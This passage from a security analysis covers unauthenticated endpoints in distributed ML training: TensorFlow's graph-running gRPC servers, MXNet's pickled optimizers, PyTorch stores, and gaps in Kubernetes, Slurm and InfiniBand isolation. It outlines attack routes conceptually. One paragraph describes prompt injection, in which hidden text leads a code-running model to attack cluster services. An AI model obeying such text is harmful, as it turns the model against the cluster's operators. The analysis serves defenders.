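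The optional setting NCCL_OOB_NET_ENABLE moves a bootstrap exchange from the bootstrap sockets to the data network. If that network uses RDMA, TLS no longer encrypts the exchange.

NVIDIA also keeps adding routes that don't use sockets. The release notes for NCCL 2.31.2 describe a new transport for Blackwell GPUs, in which programs on the GPU read and write remote memory directly, and an extension that lets GPUs start transfers over Amazon's network hardware. As more traffic moves to such routes, TLS on NCCL's sockets will cover a smaller share of it.

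A debug log can show whether a job uses TCP or RDMA. With NCCL_DEBUG set to INFO, the older version of NCCL logged at start-up whether it had found RDMA cards and which ones it was using. Operators who rely on TLS should check the log in a trial run on the actual cluster, because the same script may use TCP on one set of machines and RDMA on another.

### Who can turn it on

Unlike Gloo, NCCL has no documented environment variable that turns on encryption, so the call to ncclSetEncryption has to come from the application's code.

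PyTorch normally makes the calls to NCCL in a PyTorch job, so users who want encryption need either a PyTorch option or a way to call NCCL's encryption function themselves before init_process_group. Calling it themselves seems possible because the setting applies to the whole process, but the script would have to use the same copy of NCCL as PyTorch, and that copy would have to be built with TLS. NVIDIA's own Python interface doesn't make this easier, as the 2.32 manual lists no encryption function for it.

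It is less certain whether AMD's version, RCCL, supports encryption. AMD's *Types* describes the encryption settings in the same words as NVIDIA's manual. AMD has added notes to other entries on that page where RCCL behaves differently, but not to this one. RCCL may therefore support the option fully, or AMD may have copied the text with the rest of the manual. A simple first check would be to run RCCL with a key that is too short, which a working implementation should reject.

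NVIDIA also leaves the application to deliver the key to every process. In a PyTorch job, the open TCPStore is unsuitable for this, so the scheduler or launcher has to supply the key another way, such as in a file that only the job's user can read. If many jobs on a cluster share one account, other people's jobs could read that file too.

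## TensorFlow's gRPC server and MXNet's parameter server

Gloo and NCCL add and copy the numbers that peers send, but TensorFlow and MXNet each have an endpoint that also accepts instructions. A TensorFlow server runs any computation graph that a client sends. An MXNet parameter server receives its optimizer, the rule for updating the parameters, as a pickled Python object and runs it.

*ByzShield* (2020) names both frameworks as examples of the parameter-server arrangement. In practice, operators often divide a large model among several servers.

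### How a TensorFlow server receives and runs a graph

The operator first describes the cluster by listing the address of every process under a named group, which TensorFlow calls a "job". An example in TensorFlow's *server_lib.py* lists three addresses under "worker" and two under "ps" (parameter server), all on port 2222. All five processes train one model together, even though they belong to different jobs.

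Each process then creates a tf.distribute.Server object (originally tf.train.Server, a name now deprecated) from the cluster description and its own place in it. The server uses gRPC, Google's open-source library for remote procedure calls, and by default starts as soon as the process creates it. The process usually then calls join, which waits forever. In an older release, TensorFlow's developers noted that they had not yet implemented a clean shutdown, so the port probably stayed open until the process ended.

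The servers now wait for a client, which can be any program that connects to one of them. In the original design, a computation runs as follows:

1. The client sends a graph. Each entry names an operation and its inputs, and can also name the machine that should run it.
2. The server that received the graph divides it by machine and registers each part with the server there.
3. The client asks for a result, and the servers run their parts, fetching tensors from each other as needed.
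4. The first server returns the result to the client.

*Distributed TensorFlow*, a copy of the framework's old guide, begins with a graph that holds one line of text. The client sends the graph to a server, which runs it and returns the text. During training, most of the traffic consists of parameters and gradients. According to *Designing a Micro-Benchmark Suite to Evaluate gRPC for TensorFlow* (2018), the parameter servers hold the master copies of the variables, and workers request them over gRPC as needed. TensorFlow 2 hides much of this by automatically turning Python functions into graphs, but the servers still run what a client sends.

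None of the steps verifies the client's identity. TensorFlow acknowledges in its security policy that the default server accepts connections from anywhere and runs graphs without any checks. An outsider can therefore run a graph without a vacant place in the job, which the attacker needed in the PyTorch RPC demonstrations.

One reachable port may expose the whole cluster, because the server listening on it passes parts of the graph to the other servers. If a firewall blocks the office network from reaching four of the five servers in the example, an attacker on that network could probably still use the fifth to run operations on all of them.

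Any node in a TensorFlow cluster, including a hostile worker, can also run arbitrary operations anywhere in the cluster. In *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) wanted to protect TensorFlow training with rules like Krum, which discard suspicious gradients. They found that such a rule was not enough on its own, because a hostile worker could keep overwriting the parameters on the server instead of submitting gradients. Honest workers did much the same in TensorFlow's own distributed training example, where each one repeatedly updated the shared parameters directly.

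### Why a graph is a program

A TensorFlow graph can do more than arithmetic, although it contains no source code and is therefore easy to mistake for data. Some operations create loops and branches. Others, such as ReadFile and WriteFile, let a graph load training examples or store results. A graph running on a server can read a file and return the contents as its result, which the server sends to whoever asked.

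TensorFlow advises users to treat loading an untrusted graph as running arbitrary code. Most of the evidence for this comes from malicious model files, which contain the same kind of graph.

Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious AI Models*, used a language model to search the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 for operations that access files or the network but whose names don't suggest it, then checked the results by hand. Their examples include operations for building datasets, filling lookup tables, saving tensors, printing and debugging. Scanners that look for ReadFile and WriteFile miss these operations.

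They found no operation that starts a program directly, so one of their two demonstrations writes a file that the machine runs later. Both demonstrations also call Python helper functions from inside the graph. TensorFlow doesn't normally save the body of such a function with the model, so the list of operations is better evidence than the demonstrations.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tests a detector that monitors a model while it runs. The detector caught all four of the attacks it was tested on, which come from an earlier study by Zhu and colleagues and use legitimate TensorFlow operations. One attack plants a Python file that replaces widely used libraries, another sends a private file to the attacker, a third reveals the victim's IP address, and the fourth adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in to the machine.

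A graph can therefore lead to full remote access. These attacks require the victim to load the attacker's model first, but with an open TensorFlow server, the attacker can send the graph directly and has no model scanner to evade.

An attacker who can send any graph may also be able to exploit memory corruption bugs that TensorFlow doesn't count as vulnerabilities. It treats memory corruption in an operation as a security issue only if a harmless production model can trigger it.

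### Which credentials the server uses

The gRPC library supports TLS. A program that opens a gRPC port passes in a credentials object, which determines whether connections are encrypted and whether the two sides have to prove their identity. TensorFlow's Python class, *tf.distribute.Server*, gives operators no way to supply a credentials object. According to the current documentation, its constructor takes the cluster description, the process's place in the cluster, a protocol, general settings and whether to start immediately, but has no argument for a certificate or key.

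In TensorFlow's C++ code, the default server gets its credentials from a function named GetServerCredentials, which apparently returns the type that gRPC calls "insecure". In the forum question *is tls supported in distributed tensorflow grpc communication*, JRH pointed to this function in version 1.14, concluded that TensorFlow didn't seem to support TLS, and asked whether there were plans to add it. One unanswered forum question is weak evidence, but it agrees with TensorFlow's security policy, according to which the default server sends messages unencrypted.

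Other developers can substitute their own server through a registration mechanism in TensorFlow's source code, and the protocol setting selects the implementation. One RDMA server registered this way is based on the default gRPC server, and TensorFlow uses it when the protocol is "grpc+verbs".

A developer could probably add a TLS server in the same way, by replacing GetServerCredentials and registering the result under a new protocol name. The connecting side would also have to change, because each server is a client of the others. The new server must also require a certificate from every client, because ordinary TLS doesn't authenticate clients. These changes involve writing C++ and installing the new build on every machine, so an operator can't use this method to turn on TLS in a prebuilt package.

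*secureTF* (2021) instead secures the traffic between machines with a network layer outside TensorFlow, so the training program doesn't have to do anything. secureTF depends on SGX, a feature of some Intel processors that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine. GPUs don't have SGX, so secureTF supports training only on CPUs.

The tf.data service, a newer part of TensorFlow, prepares training data on separate machines so that the GPUs don't have to wait for it. A dispatcher distributes the work to workers, which receive the preparation steps as graphs and run them. The service offers operators no better protection than the older server. The settings in TensorFlow's *tf.data.experimental.service.DispatcherConfig* and *tf.data.experimental.service.WorkerConfig* include a port and a protocol, such as "grpc", but no credentials.

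By default, the dispatcher and its workers can use any free port, so an operator who has blocked port 2222 may still have data workers listening on other ports.

### Where TensorFlow still starts these servers

Most users now distribute training by choosing one of TensorFlow's "strategies", and some of these start gRPC servers:

| Strategy | Typical use | Does it involve gRPC servers? |
|---|---|---|
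| MirroredStrategy | Several GPUs in one machine | No |
| CentralStorageStrategy | One machine, with the parameters kept in one place | No |
| MultiWorkerMirroredStrategy | Several machines, each with full copies of the model | Yes, TensorFlow starts one in each worker |
| ParameterServerStrategy | Workers and separate parameter servers | Yes, the operator's script starts them |
| TPUStrategy | Google's TPU chips | Yes, if the program controls TPUs on another machine |

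The gRPC server is easiest to overlook with MultiWorkerMirroredStrategy, which reads the cluster description from the TF_CONFIG environment variable and opens the port itself. The script doesn't explicitly start a server, and the gradients may travel through NCCL, so an operator could reasonably think that NCCL's endpoints are the only ones.

With ParameterServerStrategy, the script creates a tf.distribute.Server on each worker and parameter server, while a separate coordinator sends them work. *Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) notes that this strategy assumes trusted machines that are always available.

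TensorFlow's official guide and tutorials still use tf.distribute.Server, so these servers are not confined to TensorFlow 1. Researchers also still train with tf.distribute strategies. *Machine Learning for Consistency Violation Faults Analysis* (2025), for example, describes using them to train a model on several nodes but does not specify which strategy was used.

TensorFlow's ModelServer runs trained models that its operator chooses, and clients normally send only inputs, such as an image to classify. Unlike a client of tf.distribute.Server, a client who can reach ModelServer's port can't submit a new graph.

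### Push and pull in MXNet

MXNet was once Amazon's preferred framework for deep learning. The Apache Software Foundation retired it in September 2023 and moved it to the Attic, its archive for projects that have ended. Old installations still work, but their users can't expect more security fixes from the project.

A distributed MXNet job has processes in three roles. The *scheduler* coordinates startup by collecting each process's address and sharing it with the others. The *servers* hold the parameters in a key-value store called KVStore, where each key identifies one array of parameters, such as the weights of one layer. The *workers* compute gradients.

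Workers use two main operations. A *push* sends a gradient for a key to the server, and a *pull* fetches the current parameters. Suppose four workers push the gradients 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for a parameter whose value is 1.0. In synchronous mode, the server waits for all four and applies the optimizer once. With averaging and a step size of 0.1, this gives

1.0 − 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.98

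and all four workers pull 0.98. In asynchronous mode, the server updates the parameter after every push, so a fast worker doesn't have to wait for a slow one.

MXNet's KVStore handles arrays of numbers and does arithmetic on them, whereas PyTorch's TCPStore treats every value as a string of bytes. Pushing and pulling these arrays therefore doesn't run code by itself. However, Apache MXNet's *MXNet Security Best Practices* warns that the framework can't authenticate the machines in a training job and that they exchange data in plain text. An attacker who impersonates a worker could probably pull the whole model.

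An unauthenticated client could probably push false gradients too. In asynchronous mode, each false gradient would change the model immediately. In synchronous mode, the server seems to count pushes without checking who sent them, so a false gradient could complete a round in place of one from a slower worker.

### The optimizer that arrives as a pickle

The server needs an optimizer before it can apply gradients. The simplest kind subtracts the gradient times a step size from the parameters. Others keep a running average of past gradients or adjust the step size for each parameter. MXNet lets users write their own.

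When a worker calls kvstore.set_optimizer to choose the optimizer, MXNet pickles the optimizer and sends it to the servers. According to Apache MXNet, a server doesn't validate the pickle and "simply executes the code trusting the sender". An ordinary optimizer's pickle holds the name of a class and its settings, and the server looks up its own copy of the class. But a hostile pickle can run code as soon as the server unpickles it.

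A hostile optimizer may also benefit the attacker after the server has unpickled it. The server calls the optimizer at every update, so it can read every gradient that reaches the server and change every result. For example, it could work normally for days and then alter a few parameters just before the workers save the model.

Apache MXNet describes the sender of the pickle as a worker, which suggests a hostile member of the cluster. An outsider who can reach a server and follow its message format could probably send the pickle too, because the servers don't authenticate workers.

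The attack works only from workers to servers. When a worker pulls parameters, it receives arrays and doesn't unpickle them, so an attacker who has taken over a server can give every worker a corrupted model but can't use an ordinary pull to run code on the workers.

### Stopping a job

An attacker can stop an MXNet job without sending a pickled object. Apache MXNet warns that anyone on the same network can overwhelm or crash the scheduler or a server by sending it enough data. A job has one scheduler and often far fewer servers than workers, so the attacker has few important targets. If a server goes down, the workers can no longer update the part of the model it holds.

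Damaskinos and colleagues noted that by default TensorFlow waited indefinitely for a remote machine that didn't respond. A hostile worker could therefore stop a job by going silent. In PyTorch, Gloo and NCCL connections eventually time out. A client can also exhaust a TensorFlow server's memory with a large graph. TensorFlow's developers don't consider it a vulnerability if one model brings down a server, because operators can use measures such as rate limits and automatic restarts.

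### Which route gives an attacker more

The pickle gives an attacker more power over a single machine, while the graph can reach more machines:

| | TensorFlow graph | MXNet optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can choose | TensorFlow's operations, their inputs and their order | Any Python function on the server and its arguments |
| How the attacker starts a program | Usually by writing a file that something else runs, or through a memory bug | Directly, while the server reads the pickle |
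| Machines within reach | Every TensorFlow server in the cluster | The parameter servers |

On a typical training machine, an attacker who can submit a graph has almost as much power as one who can send a pickle. Training processes often run as root in a container, so a graph that can write files can plant code in many places. The difference matters more on a locked-down machine. If the process can write only to a data directory, the attacker with a graph may have nowhere useful to plant a file, while the attacker with a pickle can still run Python. Both can read whatever the process can read.

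Graphs look easier to restrict, because TensorFlow could check each operation before running it. Blocking specific operations would probably miss some dangerous ones, since Nabeel and Starov found a printing operation that can write to files and a debugging operation that can send data over the network. It would be safer to permit only arithmetic, reading and updating variables, and sending tensors, which make up much of a training step. Scripts that load data or save checkpoints on the servers would then need another way to do so.

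Even a short list of permitted operations wouldn't protect the model, because training requires the server to let clients read and update its variables. An attacker could use the same operations to copy or overwrite the parameters, and could exploit any memory bug in a permitted operation.

Damaskinos and colleagues patched TensorFlow so that parameter servers discard all graphs from other machines, and only the parameter server builds the graph for the job. This stops a hostile worker from overwriting the parameters directly. They say the patch prevents workers from running code on any other node, but the mechanism they describe covers only parameter servers. Workers still have to accept graphs, so one worker could presumably still attack another.

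Guerraoui and colleagues built Garfield, a library for training with machines that may be faulty or hostile. Each machine has its own graph and can make two main requests to other machines, one for gradients and one for models. A hostile machine can answer with false numbers, which Garfield tries to filter out, but its answer can't add operations to another machine's graph.

MXNet's way of sending optimizers would have been simpler to fix, even though the pickle is the more powerful route of attack. MXNet already had names for its built-in optimizers, such as "sgd", so a worker could have sent a name and a few numbers, and the server could have rejected unknown names. Users with their own optimizers would have had to install them on the servers beforehand. Since the project has ended, anyone who still depends on MXNet would have to make this change themselves.

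### CVE records

Neither graph execution in TensorFlow's server nor MXNet's pickled optimizer appears to have its own CVE. TensorFlow's graph execution is unlikely to receive one because, under TensorFlow's policy, a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it occurs in a use that the policy describes as safe.

MXNet did receive a CVE for its scheduler's listening address. According to NIST's *CVE-2018-1281 Detail* (2018), operators could set this address with DMLC_PS_ROOT_URI, but versions before 1.0.0 ignored it and listened on every interface. Someone who chose 127.0.0.1 to test a job on one machine therefore opened the port to the whole network. vLLM's developers made almost the same mistake with TCPStore, which led to CVE-2025-47277.

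NIST classified the MXNet flaw as an exposure of sensitive information. That may understate the flaw, because an attacker who reached the scheduler could perhaps have joined the job as a worker during start-up and sent the servers a malicious pickle. The fix corrected the scheduler's address but didn't change how the servers handled the optimizer.

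## How these ports become reachable on shared clusters

To attack a training job's ports, an outsider needs a network route to them. A single-user cluster on a private network may not provide one. But GPUs are expensive, so companies and universities usually share them among many people, and an attacker who controls one user's programs may be able to connect to another user's job.

### Cloud machines with public addresses

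A cloud machine often has a public address so that its user can log in remotely. Many providers forward traffic for that address to the machine's private address. A user who lists the machine's network interfaces sees only the private address and may not realize that the internet could reach a port on the machine. TCPStore listens on every interface, so it accepts the forwarded traffic too.

The provider's firewall normally blocks incoming connections until the user allows them. Because workers use unpredictable ports, a user whose job times out during start-up may open every port. The risk depends on which source addresses the firewall rule allows. Other machines can't connect if the rule allows only the job's own machines. A rule that allows any address exposes the ports to other machines, but the job runs equally well, so the user has no reason to correct it.

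A laboratory's own machines can have the same problem. In the PyTorch forum thread *Trouble launching on multiple nodes*, a user described two machines linked by Ethernet and InfiniBand, the first of which also had a public address on a separate connection. The user found that PyTorch used the public interface even when the address was set to "localhost", and asked how to open the store on only one interface. A reply recommended the launcher's rendezvous endpoint setting, but that setting doesn't limit which interfaces the store listens on.

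The same user noticed that PyTorch was listening on IPv6. Linux administrators can write separate firewall rules for IPv4 and IPv6, so someone who closes the port only for IPv4 may leave it open for IPv6.

Internet scans can give only a rough idea of how many training jobs are exposed this way. Most of a job's ports change from run to run, and the job may end before the next scan. These scans also miss jobs that only other users of the same cluster can reach.

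### Kubernetes pods accept connections from each other

Many companies run training jobs on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster. It groups containers into pods, and each pod normally has its own network address. Administrators usually divide the cluster among teams by giving each team a namespace. With suitable permissions, namespaces prevent one team from, for example, deleting another team's jobs, but they don't separate the teams' network traffic. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod accepts all incoming connections by default.

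Administrators can restrict connections with a network policy, which selects certain pods and lists the connections they may accept. Once a policy for incoming traffic selects a pod, the pod accepts only the connections that at least one policy allows, plus those from the machine it runs on. Policies can only add permissions, so if one policy allows all incoming connections to a pod, no other policy can block any of them.

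One extra hyphen in a policy file can make the policy much too broad. Suppose a policy is meant to admit pods labelled "trainer" from namespaces labelled "vision". If the two conditions form one entry, a pod has to meet both. An extra hyphen splits them into two entries, and the policy then admits every pod in the "vision" namespaces and any pod labelled "trainer" in the policy's own namespace.

As of version 1.36, the standard policy interface also cannot set a default for all namespaces at once, although some third-party products can. A new team's namespace is therefore open until someone adds a policy to it.

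### A compromised notebook and another team's job

Suppose a researcher in team A, working in a Jupyter notebook that runs in a pod, installs a malicious package that gives an intruder control of the pod. In another namespace, team B is running the sixteen-worker job from the earlier example in two pods, using PyTorch's launcher with the c10d rendezvous. The cluster has no network policies.

Kubernetes doesn't let the intruder view or change team B's pods through its management interface. However, the notebook can connect to them directly over the network:

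| Endpoint in team B's job | Can the notebook reach it? | What the intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous store | Yes, on port 29400 by default | Replace the pickled list of participants and run code in both pods |
| Workers' store | Yes, after finding its port | Read, change or delete entries |
| NCCL and Gloo sockets | Yes, after finding their ports | Try to take a worker's place during start-up |
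| NCCL's RAS client port | No, because it accepts only local connections | Nothing directly |
| NVLink and shared memory | No | Nothing directly |

The rendezvous store is the most dangerous of these. The agents in both pods keep unpickling the list of participants while the job runs, so the intruder can still attack after start-up.

A single network policy could stop this attack by allowing pods in team B's namespace to accept connections only from each other. The two training pods could still communicate on any port, but the notebook's connections would fail. Blocking all incoming connections would also stop the attack, but the job could not start because the training pods could not connect to each other.

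A policy in team A's namespace could also block the connection, because Kubernetes requires the policies on both sides to allow it. But team B would then depend on every other team in the cluster having such a policy.

An attacker may also use a language model to get into the cluster. vLLM can connect a model to a demonstration tool that runs the model's Python code in a container, which has no network isolation by default. An attacker could hide instructions in text the model reads and get it to write code that attacks other services. The vLLM project warns that these may include PyTorch's distributed endpoints.

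### When a network policy doesn't protect a job

Kubernetes relies on a network plugin to enforce network policies. If the plugin doesn't support policies, Kubernetes still accepts them, but they have no effect. According to Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*, clusters on its cloud platform up to Kubernetes 1.29 used Flannel by default, which doesn't support policies. From version 1.30, they use Cilium, which does. Team B could have written a correct policy on an older cluster and gained no protection.

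If team B creates the policy and the job together, the pods may start before the plugin has processed the policy. They would then be unprotected during start-up, when an outsider has the best chance of taking a worker's place. Adding a policy during an attack may not stop it, because some plugins leave existing connections open.

#### Jobs that use the host's network

Some training jobs bypass the pod network and use the host machine's own network interfaces. AMD's *Security considerations*, a guide to its training framework Primus, says operators often do this for simplicity and better communication performance between machines. It warns that services in a container set up this way may be exposed on the host's network.

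Host networking also weakens network policies. Kubernetes doesn't define how policies should treat pods that use it. In the most common implementation, the network plugin can't distinguish these pods' traffic from the machine's other traffic, so it ignores the pods when applying policies. If team B switched its job to host networking, its network policy would probably stop protecting it, and the team might not notice.

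An intruder can also benefit if their own pod uses host networking. Kubernetes always allows traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on. If the compromised notebook used host networking and shared a machine with one of team B's pods, its connections would look like the machine's own traffic, and team B's policy would let them in. The security company Elastic warns in its detection rule for such pods, *Kubernetes Pod Created With HostNetwork*, that an attacker could use one to monitor the traffic of other pods on the machine or reach services that listen only on localhost. If the training job also used host networking, these services would include NCCL's RAS port.

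A legitimate exception to a policy can have the same effect. In a 2019 Red Hat bug report, a user named Samuel discussed routers that ran on the host's network and had to forward outside traffic to applications. He pointed out that a policy admitting the routers would also admit every other host-network pod, regardless of its project.

Administrators can prevent ordinary users from creating such pods by enforcing Kubernetes' "baseline" pod security rules, which forbid host networking and privileged containers (those with extensive access to the machine). But AMD lists both as common options for Primus, so a team that needs them would have to get an exemption. AMD recommends running these jobs on dedicated machines, away from services that users connect to.

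### The 2025 audit of Kubeflow

Kubeflow is an open-source platform for machine learning on Kubernetes. Companies use it to provide notebooks and training jobs to many users. *Kubeflow Security Audit* (Korczynski and Korczynski, 2025) reported 14 security issues in the platform. The two auditors, from the security company Ada Logics, examined six Kubeflow projects in August and September 2025.

Among other issues, auditors who installed Kubeflow on a test cluster found 19 resources without a network policy. They rated the problem "Moderate", which is 6 or 7 points out of 10 on their scale, and recorded its status as "Reported". They recommended denying all traffic by default and then allowing only the connections each resource needs.

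The number 19 overstates the problem in Kubeflow itself. The list includes parts of the test cluster, such as its network plugin, and kube-hunter, a security scanner that the auditors probably installed. Most of the other entries are shared services that handle logins, certificates and web traffic.

None of the 19 is a training pod, so the finding is only indirect evidence about training jobs. A standard installation left important services without network policies, but the auditors did not test whether one user's notebook could reach another user's job. In their threat model for Trainer, Kubeflow's component for distributed training, they identify a malicious or compromised cluster user as the main threat. They focus on requests that such a user sends through Kubernetes' management interface and don't discuss the ports workers use to communicate with each other.

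The audit also found a flaw that could let an intruder bypass team B's policy. The service that manages Kubeflow's notebooks accepted any request with a username in a certain header, without verifying the user's identity. An intruder who could reach this service directly might be able to pose as a member of team B and start a notebook in team B's namespace. A policy that trusts the whole namespace would then let that notebook connect to the training job. The auditors rated this finding critical but stressed that they had run out of time to complete the assessment, and other parts of Kubeflow may block the attack.

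#### Kubeflow's response

Kubeflow (2025) released version 1.11 on 15 December 2025 and listed new network policies in the release notes for five namespaces that contain shared services. These policies covered many of the resources in the audit, although Kubeflow didn't cite the audit as the reason in the notes.

In *fix*, a proposed change to Kubeflow's installation files, juhyeon-cha pointed out that Kubernetes was creating all of the new policies in Kubeflow's main namespace. A setting in one file overrode the namespace that each policy specified. The five namespaces were therefore still unprotected, probably in version 1.11 as well, even though the installation showed no error.

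The developers merged a correction on 26 February 2026 that put the policies in the right places. This required a series of exceptions so that the services could still communicate. Kubeflow released the next version, 26.03, on 22 March and listed the corrected policies among its main changes (Kubeflow, 2026).

Neither release announcement mentions network policies for users' own namespaces, where notebooks and training jobs run. Version 1.11 enforces the baseline pod security rules there, so by default an intruder can't start a pod on the host's network. But ordinary pods in different users' namespaces may still be able to connect to each other unless the administrator adds a network policy.

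CNCF (2026), the foundation that oversees Kubeflow and Kubernetes, declared Kubeflow a mature project on 17 August 2026. In its announcement, CNCF mentions that Kubeflow completed a security audit but doesn't discuss the findings. It also quotes consultant Vikas Saxena, who praises Kubernetes for encrypted traffic between services and "deny-by-default between tenants". Kubernetes can support both, but an administrator has to set them up.

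#### Training pods outside the service mesh

Kubeflow uses the Istio service mesh to encrypt and authenticate connections between services. Istio usually adds a container, called a sidecar, to each pod to handle its network traffic. If sidecars worked for training pods, they could block the notebook's connections even without a network policy.

However, training jobs often have to run without sidecars. Kubeflow's *PyTorch Training (PyTorchJob)*, the guide to its older training system, explains that PyTorch jobs don't work in a user's namespace by default because Istio adds sidecars to them. It tells users to turn the sidecar off for the job's pods or for the whole namespace. NVIDIA's *Service mesh*, in the documentation for its Run:ai cluster software, also explains how to keep sidecars out of training workloads. An administrator who sees that the mesh is active may therefore wrongly assume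 that it protects the connections between workers.

Kubeflow 1.11 added optional support for Istio's ambient mode, which works without sidecars. Ambient mode may eventually let training pods join the mesh, but it would still not protect RDMA traffic.

#### Flaws in shared services

Correct network policies can't prevent every attack between teams. Lorin Lehawany and Sven Nobis, researchers at the security company ERNW, gave a talk demonstrating ways to break out of a namespace. According to Insinuator's *KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe 2026* (2026), a post on ERNW's blog, they used real flaws in Kubeflow, Istio and Traefik, a program that routes incoming web traffic. In the summary of another version of the talk, TROOPERS's *How To Break Multi-Tenancy Again and Again in Kubernetes*, they say that network policies and pod security rules aren't enough to isolate workloads on shared clusters.

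Shared services are attractive targets because they must accept connections from many teams. An intruder who takes over one could use its permissions to reach a job that would have rejected connections from the notebook where the intruder started. As early as version 0.7, Kubeflow warned that its isolation offered no hard guarantees against malicious users.

### University and laboratory clusters

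Many universities and laboratories use Slurm instead of Kubernetes. Users log in to a shared machine and submit jobs, which Slurm assigns to machines in the cluster. The jobs often run without containers, so they use the host's network by default.

When two small jobs share a machine, the operating system keeps their files separate but normally lets any local user connect to any local port. Binding a port to localhost therefore doesn't protect a job from other users on the same machine. Users can often reserve a whole machine, which removes this route but not the one over the network between machines.

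Administrators often leave that network open because Slurm may assign any combination of machines to the next job, and a fixed firewall rule separating two machines could break a later job that uses both. To isolate jobs from each other, the cluster would have to change its firewall rules whenever a job starts or ends. On clusters that don't do this, a user on one machine can usually connect to the training ports on all the others.

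A student's stolen password could be enough to get into such a cluster. University clusters usually make home directories available on every machine, so an intruder who runs code in another user's training job could read that user's private files, alter scripts the user will run later, and keep access after the job ends.

### InfiniBand networks without partitions

Large clusters often have a second network for training traffic, usually InfiniBand. An administrator may protect the Ethernet network but forget that the same machines are also connected through InfiniBand.

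InfiniBand can separate users with partitions, which work like separate networks on the same cables. A program called the subnet manager gives each network card a list of partition keys. Every ordinary data packet carries a key, and the receiving card discards the packet if the key doesn't match one on its list. Each 16-bit key consists of a 15-bit partition number and one bit for membership type. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition, but limited members only with full members. This lets a provider connect all its customers to a shared storage server without connecting them to each other.

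Unless the administrator sets up separate partitions, all the machines normally belong to the default partition. A compromised machine can then send packets to another customer's network cards. It still needs the right memory keys and connection numbers to change data through RDMA, but separate partitions would have stopped the packets before the card checked those values.

An intruder may not need RDMA to reach a training job, because InfiniBand can also carry ordinary IP traffic. NCCL selects network interfaces whose names begin with "ib" first, so the job's bootstrap sockets may be open to everyone on the InfiniBand network even if a firewall blocks them on Ethernet.

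Kubernetes network policies do not reliably protect these ports. A policy that denies all traffic is guaranteed to block only TCP, UDP and SCTP. The network plugin determines how other protocols are treated, including RDMA over InfiniBand. The plugin also typically controls only a pod's main network interface, so even TCP traffic over a separate InfiniBand interface may bypass the policy.

AMD notes that InfiniBand is often a dedicated network but advises operators to consider attacks from compromised machines on it. Partitions between customers limit these attacks, but they don't help if the notebook and the training job belong to two teams in the same partition, which may easily happen within one company.

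### ShadowRay and the lack of records

Attackers have already exploited Ray, a comparable open-source framework that distributes Python programs across a cluster. Users can submit jobs to Ray through a web interface that did not require a login by default, so anyone who could reach the interface could run code on the cluster. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developer, Anyscale, disputed it because Ray was intended only for strictly controlled networks.

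In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using this interface since at least September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and gained access to passwords and cloud credentials. In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used Ray's own features to spread their mining software from machine to machine.

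These attacks are strong evidence that some operators expose services meant for private networks and that criminals find them. They are weaker evidence that this happens to the ports of PyTorch or TensorFlow jobs. Ray's web interface is easier to find than a port that changes with every run, because it has a well-known default port and often stays open between jobs.

The number of real attacks on these endpoints is unknown. ShadowRay did not involve TCPStore, Gloo or NCCL, and the CVE records about PyTorch RPC and vLLM are based on researchers' demonstrations.

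Such attacks could easily go unrecorded. The function that runs a PyTorch RPC call logs nothing when the call succeeds, and Kubernetes' standard policy interface can't log accepted or blocked connections. If an attack crashes a worker, the operator may blame faulty hardware or an unreliable network, and the launcher may restart the job automatically. When a job ends, its memory contents are lost, and the cluster may also delete its pods and their local files.

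The chance of discovery also depends on what the attacker does after getting in. A cryptocurrency miner slows down the GPUs, so someone will probably notice it eventually, but an intruder who copies a model and leaves may cause no visible problem. Even if investigators find stolen credentials or a miner, they may be unable to tell that the attacker got in through a training port.

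## Whether "trusted network only" is an adequate answer

The developers of these frameworks rarely deny that a stranger who reaches a training port can do serious damage, but they say the operator should keep strangers away from it. Several projects have put this trusted-network rule in writing. PyTorch, TensorFlow, MXNet and NVIDIA (for NCCL) apply it to their own communication software. vLLM and Huawei's plug-in for running PyTorch on its Ascend chips, both built on PyTorch, have also adopted it.

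| Project | What it admits | Reason given | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | No authorization or encryption; anyone with network access can run code as the user running PyTorch | Performance | Keep the distributed features off untrusted networks |
| TensorFlow | The same, for its default server | Performance | Design and build the isolation between tenants |
| Apache MXNet | No built-in security protections | None | Isolate the job, allow only the connections it needs, and don't run it as root |
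| NVIDIA (NCCL) | No encryption by default | None | Secure the network for both the bootstrap and the data |
| vLLM | All traffic between machines is insecure by default | Performance, quoting PyTorch | Use an isolated network and a firewall, and set a specific address |
| Ascend | No authentication or encryption; ports listen on all addresses | Performance, linking to PyTorch | Set firewall rules before each job and clear them afterwards |

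PyTorch's and TensorFlow's policies also define what counts as a vulnerability. PyTorch excludes every topic in the part of its policy on distributed features. TensorFlow excludes any security issue that arises because users did not isolate their tenants.

### How the wording spread

TensorFlow had this text before PyTorch did. A copy from November 2019 already described TensorFlow's server as "meant for internal communication only". PyTorch's security policy had nothing similar as late as version 1.13.1. The policy, titled *Reporting Security Issues*, was seven lines long and only explained how to report a problem.

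PyTorch later added a passage that follows TensorFlow's almost sentence by sentence, with "workload" in place of "graphs". The passage predates *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, which added rules for PyTorch's build systems. PyTorch very probably adapted TensorFlow's text, including the performance reason. PyTorch applied that reason to its collectives, RPC and TCPStore, although TensorFlow had given it for a single server.

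The warning became weaker as other projects passed it on. vLLM condensed PyTorch's passage into five points but left out that anyone on the network can run code. Ascend's one-paragraph version also omits this, though it links to the original. In *Add information on security expectations with this software*, Adams (2025) linked to PyTorch's policy from the documentation of DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models, and credited vLLM with the idea. The new sentence recommends the policy for advice on how to "securely interact with models", so a DeepSpeed user would have no reason to suspect that it concerns open ports.

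XGBoost, a library for training decision trees, takes the same position. In its *Security disclosure*, the developers tell users to make sure that nobody can tamper with the pickles its workers exchange.

### The case for the rule

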